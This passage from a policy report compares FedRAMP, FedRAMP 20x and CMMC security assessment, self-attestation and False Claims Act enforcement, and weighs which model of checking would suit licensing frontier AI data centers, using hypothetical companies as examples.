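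After that, Larkspur submitted vulnerability scans and an updated POA&M every month, and a 3PAO retested a selection of the controls every year. Denisenko complained to IT Brew that the old rules required a full scan only once a month and allowed 30 days for even the most urgent repairs. She sells faster monitoring, but her criticism is reasonable because an intruder can do a lot in 30 days.

### The official who accepts the risk

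Larkspur's 3PAO could only report its findings and make a recommendation. A named government official read the findings and decided whether the agency could accept them. This is the main difference from CMMC, where the private assessor issues the certificate and the contracting officer only checks that the contractor has one.

An official can weigh factors that a pass mark leaves out, such as how an agency will use the product. Larkspur's missing updates might be acceptable for storing trail maps but not witness statements, so the official could authorize only the first use. But the agency that asks the official to sign also wants the product, which puts pressure on the official. Critics have accused agencies of giving in to this pressure with very large providers.

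An official who signs a compute license would have less reason to hurry than a FedRAMP sponsor, because the licensing agency would not need Tamarack's services. But the official would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who had no say. Larkspur's official accepted a risk to the agency's own records, whereas if thieves took a model from Tamarack, most of the harm would fall on people outside the licensing agency.

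When a second agency wanted Larkspur, it could reuse the first one's work. Its staff would read the existing package, decide whether the service suited their own data, and sign their own ATO. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) also tells agencies to notify the program when they authorize a service. By law an agency should presume that the existing assessment is adequate unless it can demonstrate a need for more. This presumption covers only the assessment, and each agency still has to accept the risk for itself. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government had mistaken a FedRAMP authorization for a government-wide acceptance of risk.

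Reuse avoids much duplicate testing, but it also spreads mistakes, because if the first 3PAO missed a flaw, every agency that relied on its report missed it too. Agencies were slow to adopt reuse. GAO reported in December 2019 that authorizations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years, yet 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed said they didn't always use the program for their cloud services.

To end the confusion, FedRAMP renamed its decision a "FedRAMP Certification" in May 2026 and reserved the word "authorization" for the agencies' decisions. The new name can mislead anyone comparing FedRAMP with CMMC, because a government office grants a FedRAMP certification, whereas a private firm issues a CMMC certificate.

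### Who checks the 3PAOs

A firm needs approval from two organizations before FedRAMP will accept its assessments. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a nonprofit, accredits it as an inspection body, and FedRAMP then recognizes it. Under CMMC, by contrast, the Cyber AB both accredits the assessors and authorizes them to work.

Under the recognition rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, A2LA reviews each firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years. A firm has 75 days to correct any faults. If it takes longer, FedRAMP marks it as "in remediation" on the marketplace, where customers can see it, and the firm has to submit a corrective plan. A firm whose accreditation lapses loses recognition immediately. FedRAMP can also revoke recognition itself, and after a second revocation the firm can never regain it.

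FedRAMP treats assessment work by unqualified staff as invalid. A firm that has advised a provider on a service must wait two years before assessing that service. Assessment firms must also report any foreign interest, influence or control every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. These reporting requirements would suit frontier AI data centers, whose assessors would hold files worth stealing.

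One new rule, titled "Actually Do Assessments," requires a firm to complete at least two assessments every two years. The title suggests that some recognized firms had been doing none. Accreditation shows that a firm has the staff and procedures to do assessments, but a firm that never does any will probably get worse at them.

### The redesign called FedRAMP 20x

The process Larkspur followed produced a lot of documentation, much of it describing intentions. In early 2025 the heads of GSA and federal information technology pushed for faster change, and that March FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x. The older process, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, remains in use for now. FedRAMP now plans to revise its rules every year.

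FedRAMP ran pilots before it wrote the final rules. The first was open to any cloud-native software service without a sponsor, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* described submissions that ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing." The second tested Moderate-level services and drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). The Consolidated Rules for 2026, released on June 24, replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D and added Class A for newcomers.

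| | Agency path before the 2026 rules | 20x at Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A federal agency | None |
| Main evidence | Written plan, samples, screenshots | Results of automated checks |
| Open weaknesses | POA&M with deadlines | List of accepted weaknesses |
| Routine reports | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Assessor's product | Test plan, report and recommendation | Summaries in the provider's own record |
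| Government decision | Agency signs an ATO, then FedRAMP lists the service | FedRAMP certifies, then each agency signs its own ATO |

The core of 20x is a set of 46 key security indicators, each a short statement of a result that the provider must keep achieving. For instance, a provider must persistently review its systems to make sure they limit inbound and outbound network traffic. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links each indicator to the relevant SP 800-53 controls, and links this one to 13. Five of the 46 indicators are optional at Class B but mandatory at Class C.

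Suppose Larkspur had waited and applied in November 2026. To meet the traffic indicator at Class C, it would need at least two automated checks. One might read the firewall settings every hour, and the other might try to send a harmless file to a forbidden address and confirm that the attempt fails. Larkspur would record the results in JSON, a plain format that an agency could load into its own tools. It would also have to supply six months of results or, if its checks were too new for that, have them running and commit to building up the history. Class D requires four checks per indicator and 18 months of results.

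When Larkspur applies, it must have confirmed the contents of its package within the previous seven days, and its independent assessment must be no more than three months old. After certification, it reports quarterly and must notify the government of some security incidents in as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

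This largely answers Davies's complaint that CMMC assessments capture a single moment. A firewall that someone opened in March would show up in March's results. But an automated check covers only the systems its author included. If Tamarack's hourly script checked a list of firewalls that omitted the backup link, it would report success every hour for two years. FedRAMP tries to prevent this with another indicator, which calls for software-generated inventories drawn from authoritative sources. These should catch a forgotten virtual server but are less likely to catch a cable that an engineer plugged in by hand.

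Physical security is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to use 20x as a model for data centers. FedRAMP links the 46 indicators to SP 800-53 controls, but none of those controls comes from the catalog's physical protection family. That makes sense for a software company that rents its servers, because someone else guards the building. But the building would be a large part of what a license for a frontier data center covers. The Rev5 baselines include fences, alarms and visitor logs, but FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

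Under the test that replaced FedRAMP's old boundary, a system is in scope if it handles federal information or is likely to affect that information's confidentiality, integrity or availability, according to whalermike's *FedRAMP 20x Moderate Pilot active*, a page on a personal site. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot certification at Class C. The cluster on which OpenAI trains its next model is probably outside that certification's scope, as long as no federal data goes there.

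FedRAMP's old baselines often specified a value where SP 800-53 left a blank, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. Providers now choose most of these values themselves, and FedRAMP encourages them to compete on quality. Agencies can compare two document services and buy the better one, but a regulator licensing Tamarack has nothing to compare. If the scheme let Tamarack choose its own data cap, Tamarack would decide how strict the condition was.

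### Sponsors, and how far 20x has got

Many companies used to fail at the first step because they couldn't find a sponsor. No agency wanted to do the work for a product it hadn't yet bought. Applicants under 20x don't need a sponsor. Rev5 applicants generally still do, although in August FedRAMP opened a temporary route for some companies that had lost their sponsor or completed an earlier readiness review, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

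Without a sponsor, the first official to judge a service works for FedRAMP and has no use for the product, so needing it doesn't push the official to approve it. But FedRAMP has its own incentive to approve services, because it wants a much bigger market and measures its success by the number of certifications. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* reports that FedRAMP has said it will keep going "until we are running with thousands" of certifications.

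FedRAMP has issued few of these certifications so far. In early November 2026, FedScoop found seven at Class A and one full certification at Class C, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. No company had a full Class B or Class D certification. Another 26 companies had received limited pilot certifications, under rules that required less assurance than the final ones, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Nearly 100 products were in the pipeline, including some from Anthropic.

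Class D, the level closest to what a frontier facility would need, is still at the proposal stage. On October 15, FedRAMP (2026) published draft pilot requirements for cloud-hosted services. Unless 20x opens Class D before the June 2027 cutoff, new applicants will have no route to the highest level.

### What remains for the assessor

FedRAMP now calls a 3PAO an "independent assessment service" and has also changed the assessor's job. When FedRAMP itself makes the decision, the assessor writes no separate test plan or report. It also makes no overall recommendation, according to the assessor guidance in FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. On the legacy path, the sponsoring agency still relies on the assessor for a complete recommendation and can ask for the traditional documents.

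FedRAMP instead asks whether the provider did what it documented and whether that produces the intended result. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to examine the measures at a technical level, reading the underlying code where appropriate, and not to rely only on documents or screenshots. For Larkspur's traffic check, an assessor would confirm that the script runs, then check whether it covers every part of the network and would detect a firewall that someone had opened. This is harder than comparing a security plan with the requirements, and a firm that built its business on reading those plans may not have staff who can do it.

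The assessor's summaries go into a record that the provider maintains. Larkspur would therefore hold the only official account of its own examination. To guard against tampering, the rules require the assessor to verify that Larkspur hasn't changed the meaning of the summaries. The assessor also joins FedRAMP's review to explain the findings and any disagreements. This discussion may be more useful than the old recommendation, which nearly always had to be yes or no.

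Assessors may now give advice during the assessment, as long as they don't tell the provider how to pass. They may not enforce unwritten requirements, which FedRAMP calls "ghost rules." This ban protects providers from an assessor's personal preferences. It could also lead a cautious assessor to ignore a danger outside the written rules, although the summary is supposed to cover risks that matter to customers.

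Assessments no longer have to come from a private firm recognized by FedRAMP. At Class C, a provider needs an assessment at least once a year, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) allows either a recognized firm or FedRAMP itself to carry it out. At Class A, the provider may instead rely on a recent review under another scheme, such as SOC 2 Type II, in which an accounting firm reports on how well a company's controls worked over a period of months.

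### How CMMC relies on FedRAMP

CMMC depends on FedRAMP whenever a contractor keeps military data in the cloud. Suppose Harlan Tool, the machine shop, wants to store its missile-bracket drawings on Larkspur. The C3PAO that assesses Harlan has no right to inspect Larkspur, and having every contractor's assessor test the same service would be wasteful.

The CMMC regulation therefore lets Harlan use either a service with a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level or higher, or one that meets "equivalent" requirements. If Larkspur is authorized, the C3PAO looks it up on the marketplace, then checks the connection from Harlan's office and the controls that Larkspur leaves to its customers. Harlan's certificate then rests partly on the work of a different assessor, accredited by a different body, and on an agency's decision about its own data.

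Equivalency is for services without a FedRAMP authorization. The Pentagon had required it in contracts since 2016 without clearly defining it, so providers could more or less declare themselves equivalent. A memorandum of December 21, 2023, from the Pentagon's chief information officer ended that by requiring a recognized 3PAO to assess the service and find that it meets every control in the Moderate baseline. The provider must fix any weakness the assessment finds and have the 3PAO confirm the fix.

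An equivalent service faces a stricter test on open weaknesses than an authorized one, which can carry them for months. The Pentagon's position makes more sense given who accepts the risk. For an authorized service, a government official has read the list of weaknesses and accepted them. No official has done that for an equivalent service, so it should have no weaknesses left to accept. The contractor has to confirm the evidence and approve the service for its own use. A forty-person machine shop, for example, has to judge several hundred pages about a cloud provider's encryption and access controls, and will probably rely on the 3PAO's judgment.

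This requirement still applies despite the suspension of CMMC's third-party assessments, because it is in the older contract clause on CUI. Harlan now assesses itself, but its cloud provider may still need an outside assessor.

Since FedRAMP's redesign, a provider that seeks equivalency under the 2023 memorandum has to produce documents that FedRAMP no longer wants from its own applicants. The memorandum requires a system security plan, an assessment plan, an assessment report and a POA&M. FedRAMP has replaced the security plan, abolished the POA&M, and dropped the assessment plan and separate report where it makes the authorization decision itself.

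FedRAMP does not recognize CMMC certification in return. In January 2026 it proposed to accept CMMC Level 2 as one basis for its entry tier, Class A, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. The final list for Class A leaves out CMMC and has SOC 2 Type II, earlier FedRAMP reviews and GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments.

A compute license that borrowed FedRAMP's requirements would face the same problem when those requirements changed. The diffusion rule, for example, refers to FedRAMP High, and FedRAMP no longer has a level by that name.

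## Four views on who should do the checking

An agency that licensed AI data centers could copy CMMC's rules or FedRAMP's, but it would still have to decide who does the checking. Companies and officials argued over that question through the second half of 2026. They held four main views, and one company, Redspin, proposed a mixture of all four. In replying to the Pentagon's request for comments on CMMC, organizations stated the rival positions more bluntly than any regulation does. Most of these organizations stand to gain or lose from the outcome. They were also writing about machine shops and universities, and some of their arguments are weaker or stronger when applied to a frontier AI data center.

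### Accredited private certifiers

The Cyber AB's response, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), signed by its chief executive, Matthew Travis, gives the fullest defense of private certifiers. (The DIB is the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military.) The response states, "There is absolutely no substitute for third-party verification."

Travis arrives at third-party certification by elimination. He argues that the Pentagon can't stop buying from industry and can't let suppliers neglect its data, so it has three options: self-attestation, government inspection and third-party certification. He says the Pentagon has evidence that self-attestation fails, even when companies face penalties under the False Claims Act. He praises DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own team of assessors, but thinks the department could never make it large enough to cover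 the whole supply base.

The argument for ruling out government inspection depends on how many companies must be inspected. An inspectorate for a few dozen frontier facilities would be much smaller than one for tens of thousands of contractors, so there would need to be some other reason to prefer private firms for compute licensing.

Travis's case against self-attestation is harder to rebut, partly because he includes his own organization in it. The Cyber AB has to meet the same 110 requirements as a Level 2 contractor. It assessed itself, paid for a practice assessment, and then had its official assessment by DIBCAC. Travis admits that the self-assessments were less rigorous than the two outside checks. He blames an inherent conflict of interest, since the technical staff who would report a gap to their managers are the same people the gap would make look bad. This conflict can weaken an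 assessment even if nobody lies. At Tamarack, the team that forgot the backup link would have the same conflict. Travis's admission supports the Cyber AB's case, but it is more believable because it also embarrasses a body that accredits assessors.

Travis's answer to the complaint about cost is less convincing. He points out that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, and that they have met the same requirements that small contractors call unaffordable. But C3PAOs are cybersecurity companies, so their success doesn't tell us much about whether a forty-person machine shop like Harlan Tool could afford to do the same. Travis also concedes that some firms that tried to become C3PAOs failed.

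Jacob Hill of Summit Seven, a company that sells compliance services to defense contractors, makes a similar case in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*. Hill says contractors report high scores and DIBCAC's assessors then give them much lower ones. DIBCAC has few auditors, so dropping private assessors would leave the Pentagon without the one tool that can grow with demand.

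The people who hold this view have an obvious interest in it. The Cyber AB is the only accreditation body for CMMC, and Travis warned that the firms in the scheme would not survive another long pause while the Pentagon rewrote its rules. In its *CMMC RFI Response* (2026), Schellman, a C3PAO that assesses companies against more than 90 security frameworks, urged the Pentagon to keep the program and stop requiring duplicate evidence. Letting companies reuse evidence from their other certificates would save them money and make those certificates, which Schellman also sells, more valuable.

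Travis did propose changes that would make certification cheaper. He would reduce the minimum number of certified assessors on each team from three to two. He would also let a company that changes its network pay for a "delta" assessment of the change alone. A significant change now triggers a complete new assessment, which discourages firms from improving their systems. Delta assessments would suit an AI data center, which may replace much of its hardware during the three years a certificate lasts.

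Another of his proposals would suit it badly. CMMC assessors must pass a federal background investigation that takes several months, and Travis would replace it with a commercial one. He notes that most contractor employees who handle the data face no such investigation, and that FedRAMP doesn't require one for assessors of Low and Moderate services. His argument is reasonable for machine shops, but an assessor at Tamarack would learn how the site guards its model weights, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit that assessor.

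### Government inspectors where the stakes are highest

CMMC's own regulation assigns assessments at Level 3, the most sensitive tier, to government officials at DIBCAC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends its own inspectors to nuclear power plants. The reasoning is that officials don't depend on the companies they inspect for business. Officials can also use classified intelligence about what attackers are doing, which a private firm may not be able to see. When an inspector misses something, the government has to answer for it.

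Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the last point when she told GovCIO Media that "you can outsource the work, but you can't outsource the risk." She was calling for more creative support for suppliers, though, not for a large force of inspectors. The July memos also removed Level 3 requirements from contracts, according to The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), although the Pentagon still assesses companies it selects.

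PreVeil, which sells encrypted storage, wants the government to check private assessors' work when contractors use a cloud service without FedRAMP authorization. Its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* suggests that the government's assessment center, DIBCAC, review the assessors' attestations twice a year and certify each service centrally, so that providers no longer have to send their full security files to thousands of customers. PreVeil also wants DIBCAC to be able to accept gaps in less critical controls, where the current rule allows none.

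PreVeil sells cloud services to contractors, so it would benefit from an easier route to approval. Its point about the files is still good, and it matters more for AI, because a thief could use any copy of Tamarack's assessment as a guide. If one private assessor tested the site and one agency read the full report, very few people would need a copy.

The main objection, which Travis and Hill both raise, is limited capacity. Officials also have their own interests, since an agency gains staff and authority by inspecting more and may hesitate to close a site that the rest of the government wants running. The Commerce Department's 2024 program for foreign data centers already follows this model for AI.

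### Self-assessment backed by the law

Since July 2026 the Pentagon has relied on contractors' own assessments, a senior executive's signature, the threat of a fraud case, and government assessments of selected companies. The main argument for this arrangement is that it keeps suppliers in the market. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes Davies's memorandum, which called the certification program then in place "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supply base quickly. If a good machine shop gives up defense work, the Pentagon loses a supplier without making any other supplier more secure.

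Small-business advocates point to the cost of compliance. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration backed the suspension, saying that compliance costs affect more than 100,000 small businesses and approach $600,000 for some. Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, cited a department estimate that Level 2 compliance costs about $150,000 on average. He was visiting Kform, a Virginia manufacturer whose chief executive, Callye Keen, described choosing every year between buying another robot, hiring another engineer and paying for compliance.

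CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports a narrower Pentagon estimate, which assumes that the company already has the required security in place. A small company's first third-party assessment would cost about $102,000, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessor. The rest covers preparation, documents and staff time. A contractor that assesses itself may not save much of the rest, because it will still want good records if it takes the threat of a fraud case seriously.

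Respondents to the Pentagon also raised costs other than the assessment. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of press reporting, describes internal Pentagon notes on 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and confusion over which information needs protection, and some also complained about the assessors' fees.

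EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, represents institutions that do military research in buildings full of students and visitors. It told the Pentagon that self-assessment would spare universities a lot of paperwork but expose even diligent ones to considerable litigation risk (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). It asked for a safe harbor, a legal protection for organizations that followed published guidance and documented their efforts in good faith.

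In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million False Claims Act settlement with two related aerospace contractors over alleged cybersecurity failures, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). A safe harbor would protect honest universities from such claims, but if lawmakers drew it too widely, a careless company could also escape liability by producing enough paperwork.

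Leslie Beavers, a former principal deputy to the Pentagon's chief information officer, would have companies assess themselves and accept legal responsibility, while the government runs cheap scans of the parts of their networks that face the public internet. Beavers told GovCIO Media that this "may not be 100%, but it'll get you 80% or 90% there." The percentages are a guess, but the idea would work at large scale because officials could scan thousands of companies without visiting any.

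It would do much less at Tamarack. A scan from the internet would probably miss an uncapped link inside the building, and it would not detect a threat from a night-shift administrator with a laptop. The fraud law also has a gap there, because it punishes false claims for government money, and an operator with only private customers may never bill the government. A license that relied on self-assessment would need its own penalties.

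### Continuous evidence in place of periodic audits

Davies told a cybersecurity conference that "compliance doesn't equal security," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She wants continuous checks that keep pace with the threat, instead of CMMC's point-in-time assessments. Beavers also wants continuous checks, and wants them to measure outcomes instead of compliance steps. FedRAMP's reformers have gone furthest in practice with 20x, in which they ask cloud providers for a running record of automated test results.

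They argue mainly that networks change quickly. A contractor can pass an assessment in March, connect a new cloud service in April, and hold a valid certificate for the next three years. Travis says the Cyber AB's own approved network could drift in the same way, because new equipment, software or services can shift the boundary that DIBCAC assessed or open a way in that nobody monitors. He therefore supports giving credit to companies that monitor their systems continuously. He would also like contractors to undergo penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, if the government helps small firms pay for them.

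Supporters of continuous evidence must still say who should do the checking. Someone has to write the automated tests, choose which machines they cover, and investigate failures. If Tamarack's staff do all this, the operator is still assessing itself, though more often. FedRAMP keeps an outside assessor for this reason, and Travis insists that a human assessor make the final judgment even when software gathers the evidence.

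Some would go further and replace independent assessment with AI-based penetration testing. McGraw argues against this in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance*, but says the suspension revived interest in it as a faster and cheaper option. A test that tries to steal data is better evidence than a written policy, but a failed attack shows only that one attacker, using one set of methods, didn't get in.

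Davies also faults CMMC for ignoring operational technology, the computers that run machinery. A manufacturer can protect every drawing and still lose its production line to an attack. A data center also has operational technology, in its power and cooling plant, and a license that dealt only with data would not cover it. The Cyber AB agrees with her on this, and Travis suggested adding operational technology requirements to Level 2 where they apply.

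The commercial interests here belong mostly to companies that sell monitoring. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* (2026) found security executives split between modest changes to third-party assessment and a broader move toward measuring outcomes. Several of the executives it quoted work for firms such as Zscaler, Fortinet and Illumio, whose customers would have more reason to buy their network security products if the Pentagon accepted monitoring data as proof of compliance. Davies has a different interest, since her department wants suppliers quickly and an automated check creates a shorter queue.

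### Redspin's mixture of the four views

Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments and advice, would combine parts of all four views. Its *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026) welcomed the pause and asked the Pentagon not to abandon independent verification altogether. Companies that hold only basic contract information would assess themselves. Those that hold CUI would do the same, but government assessors would make spot checks. Outside assessors, either private or government, would examine companies that hold the information whose loss would do the most harm, such as export-controlled technical data and information tied to critical weapons or intelligence programs.

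Redspin would also divide the security requirements into two groups. Companies would have to demonstrate the controls that reduce risk most, such as multifactor login, network segmentation, encryption and prompt repair of known flaws, and would only have to attest to the rest. Where possible, software would read the settings directly, so the Pentagon could see whether multifactor login was switched on without relying on a written statement.

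The company gives two reasons for keeping some checks on everyone with CUI. Unverified self-attestation shifts risk onto the Pentagon, and it hurts honest contractors, who must compete against rivals that may be overstating their security. Redspin favors limiting full assessments because more than 100,000 companies needed evaluation and there were roughly 100 accredited assessors.

The top category may be larger than Redspin suggests. Harlan's drawings of a missile-launcher bracket are probably export-controlled, as are many other military drawings. If every shop that holds such a drawing needs an outside assessor, much of the original queue for assessments will return. Redspin seems to anticipate this, because it also asks the Pentagon to expand the pool of people allowed to do the remaining assessments.

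Redspin's interests are also mixed. It would lose some mandatory assessments under its plan, which counts in the plan's favor. But it would keep the most demanding ones, and companies nervous about attesting on their own would still want its advice.

The Pentagon's task force has discussed options that include a narrower restart of third-party certification, according to Hive Systems, but nobody had approved one by the end of October. Representative Gil Cisneros, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that heard from small contractors in November, urged the Pentagon to focus the program on risks that warrant protection, MeriTalk reports.

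Sorting the conditions within each compute license by risk makes more sense than sorting companies, because nearly every frontier facility would land in the highest-risk group. Outside assessors could test the cap on Tamarack's weight storage and trace its chips from the factory, while the operator attested that its staff don't reuse passwords. The Commerce Department's 2025 diffusion rule did roughly the opposite, leaving operators to monitor themselves on the conditions specific to model theft.

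### Five disputed questions

The four views rest on different answers to five questions, and evidence can help with each of them.

1. **Do companies report truthfully when nobody checks?** The Pentagon's interim policy assumes that the fear of prosecution and an occasional visit will keep most of them honest. Travis and Hill say that experience has already refuted this. Travis's account of his own staff also suggests that a company can be honest and still wrong.
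2. **Can enough competent assessors exist?** Travis expected private firms to have enough people by the end of 2028. Davies saw a severe shortage, and Redspin doubts that any version of the scheme will work unless more people may do the assessing. Government inspection needs skilled staff as well, and would have to compete with private employers for them.
3. **Can an assessor be independent when the company it assesses pays the fee?** The Cyber AB treats hiring an assessor as an efficient private transaction under accreditation rules. Supporters of government inspection see a supplier with a customer to please.
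4. **Does passing show that a site could resist the attackers that matter?** Davies doubts that any one-time check can show this. Travis thinks certification works and would strengthen it with penetration tests. The requirements behind Level 2 protect unclassified data, and a state intelligence service might put far more effort into stealing a leading AI model.
5. **Do the answers change for a few dozen sites?** The supply base for weapons includes many thousands of small firms, which is why cost and assessor numbers dominate the Pentagon's debate. Frontier facilities are few and their owners are rich. That makes government inspection easier to staff and an assessor's fee trivial, but it also means that a private assessor might have only a handful of possible clients, and could hardly afford to lose one.

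## Self-reported security and the False Claims Act

Since late 2020, contractors that hold CUI have had to send the Pentagon a score showing how much of NIST SP 800-171 they have put in place. In most cases, nobody outside the company checked the score. To deter false scores, the Pentagon relied on the False Claims Act (FCA), which lets the government recover money from a company that knowingly makes false claims to get paid.

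### Reported scores and verified scores

According to GAO, a 2019 inspector general's audit prompted CMMC. The audit found companies that were not meeting their contract requirements, but it took place before contractors had to submit scores, so it couldn't measure how much they would later overstate them.

The best evidence on whether contractors overstate their security comes from DIBCAC's assessments of companies that have already scored themselves. Jacob Hill of the compliance firm Summit Seven told GovCIO Media that DIBCAC's scores come out 100 or 150 points lower than the contractors' own. That would be about a third to a half of the scale, which runs from −203 to 110. Hill was describing a general pattern, though, and didn't say how many assessments he was drawing on.

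One case is worse than Hill's pattern. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. According to Mondaq's *Logged Out*, DIBCAC assessed the company in February 2024 and scored it at −170, which is 280 points lower on a scale that spans 313. It's hard to see how ordinary decay of the network between the two assessments could account for that gap.

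Cases like this one don't show how common false scores are, because DIBCAC doesn't pick companies at random and the Justice Department publicizes only the cases that end in a settlement. Finding the true rate would require independently scoring a random sample of contractors.

Surveys of contractors can't fill the gap either. In August 2026, Kiteworks and CyberSheath released surveys of the defense industry. According to Kovacs (2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*), both found that contractors' confidence in their compliance is rising while their ability to prove it lags. Both companies sell products or services to contractors who worry about compliance. Surveys also rely on self-reporting, so a company that overrates its security on a Pentagon form will probably overrate it in a survey too.

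### How honest staff overstate

The Cyber AB's self-assessments turned out less rigorous than the outside checks that followed, though it had unusually good reasons to get the answer right. It knew the standard, faced an official assessment, and would have been embarrassed to fail. Its technical staff was small, but it had help from an outside provider it had hired to run much of its security. Even so, it says the hardest part was getting an "unvarnished accounting" of where it stood.

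Besides the conflict of interest that the Cyber AB blames, the scoring method sets a purely arithmetical trap. Suppose Harlan Tool's IT manager believes, correctly, that the shop passes 95 percent of the 320 checks in NIST's assessment guide. Reporting about 104 would seem natural, because 104 is roughly 95 percent of 110. But each requirement contains about three checks on average, and one failed check sinks the whole requirement. If the failures fall at random:

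- The chance that a requirement passes is about 0.95 multiplied by itself three times, or 86 percent.
- About 15 of the 110 requirements therefore fail.
- A failed requirement costs a little under 3 points on average, so Harlan loses about 43 points.
- The true score is about 67.

Harlan's manager has overstated the score by 37 points without lying. Harlan would also fall well below the 88 points that CMMC requires for conditional status. The same mistake can't easily produce an error of 250 points, because that would take far more failures than a careful person could overlook.

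Staff can also base their score on an incomplete inventory. Tamarack's team could answer every question correctly for the network as they remembered it and still miss the backup link, because the people who check an inventory are usually the ones who made it.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It is a civil law, so the government has to show that its case is more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses does not go to prison.

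A case starts with a claim for payment. Suppose Harlan sends the government forty invoices of $50,000 each, $2 million in all, under a contract that requires the 110 security measures. If Harlan delivers perfect brackets but ignores most of the measures, the invoices can still be false claims, because the government was paying for brackets from a shop that protected its drawings.

The company must also have acted knowingly, which under the Act includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard for it. The government needn't prove intent to defraud, but an honest mistake isn't enough. Harlan's manager, who misunderstood the arithmetic, probably wouldn't meet this standard, but a manager who typed 110 without opening the assessment guide probably would.

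The falsehood must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding test. If officials keep paying a company after they learn of a violation, a court can treat that as strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to them. This could weaken the government's cybersecurity cases. LOGZONE, for example, kept receiving Navy payments until at least March 2025, a year after DIBCAC scored it at −170.

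If the government wins, the company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of very roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. If a court decided that the missing security made Harlan's work worth 40 percent less, the loss would be $800,000, which triples to $2.4 million. Penalties on forty invoices would add between about $560,000 and $1.16 million, so Harlan would owe more than it had billed.

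Most companies settle for less than triple damages. ILC Dover's $13 million settlement included $6.5 million in restitution, so the Justice Department doubled the loss, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). LOGZONE also paid exactly double. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under The False Claims Act In 2025* explains that companies that report their own failures and cooperate can get a lower multiplier.

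The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf in a *qui tam* suit. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates, often for years, before deciding whether to take over the case. If it does, the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. A whistleblower who continues alone can receive 25 to 30 percent. The judge can also order the company to pay the whistleblower's legal costs.

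### The cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department began to use the Act systematically against poor cybersecurity in October 2021, when it announced its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Arnold & Porter counted 17 settlements by early November 2026, and Johnson Controls settled later that month. In most of these cases the company admitted nothing, so the government's claims remain allegations that no court has tested.

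The clearest case of a false score involves MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which accepted responsibility for the facts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

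The consultant's report weakened MORSECORP's legal position. Before July 2022, the company could have argued that it had misunderstood the standard. Afterwards it had its score in writing and still did nothing. A company that hires an outside expert and ignores the findings is worse off in court than one that never hired an expert, which unfortunately discourages companies from seeking outside assessments. The False Claims Act partly offsets this because its knowledge test also covers deliberate ignorance.

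The government alleged that Georgia Tech's reported score of 98 was false in a different way. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* says that the score supposedly covered the whole campus, but the campus had no single IT system. The university had allegedly scored a "fictitious" environment that handled no defense data. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research had no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and told Government Technology that they mischaracterized its commitment to cybersecurity.

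An AI data center operator could easily make this kind of error by scoring the reference design its engineers drew before construction instead of the actual building, which may have since accumulated temporary links and exceptions.

Penn State allegedly reported scores that showed some security gaps, then misstated when it would close them. The Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M* says that the university didn't pursue its repair plans across fifteen contracts with the Pentagon and NASA. Any license that lets a data center run while its operator fixes problems would depend on similar promises, so someone has to check the repairs as well as the original list of gaps.

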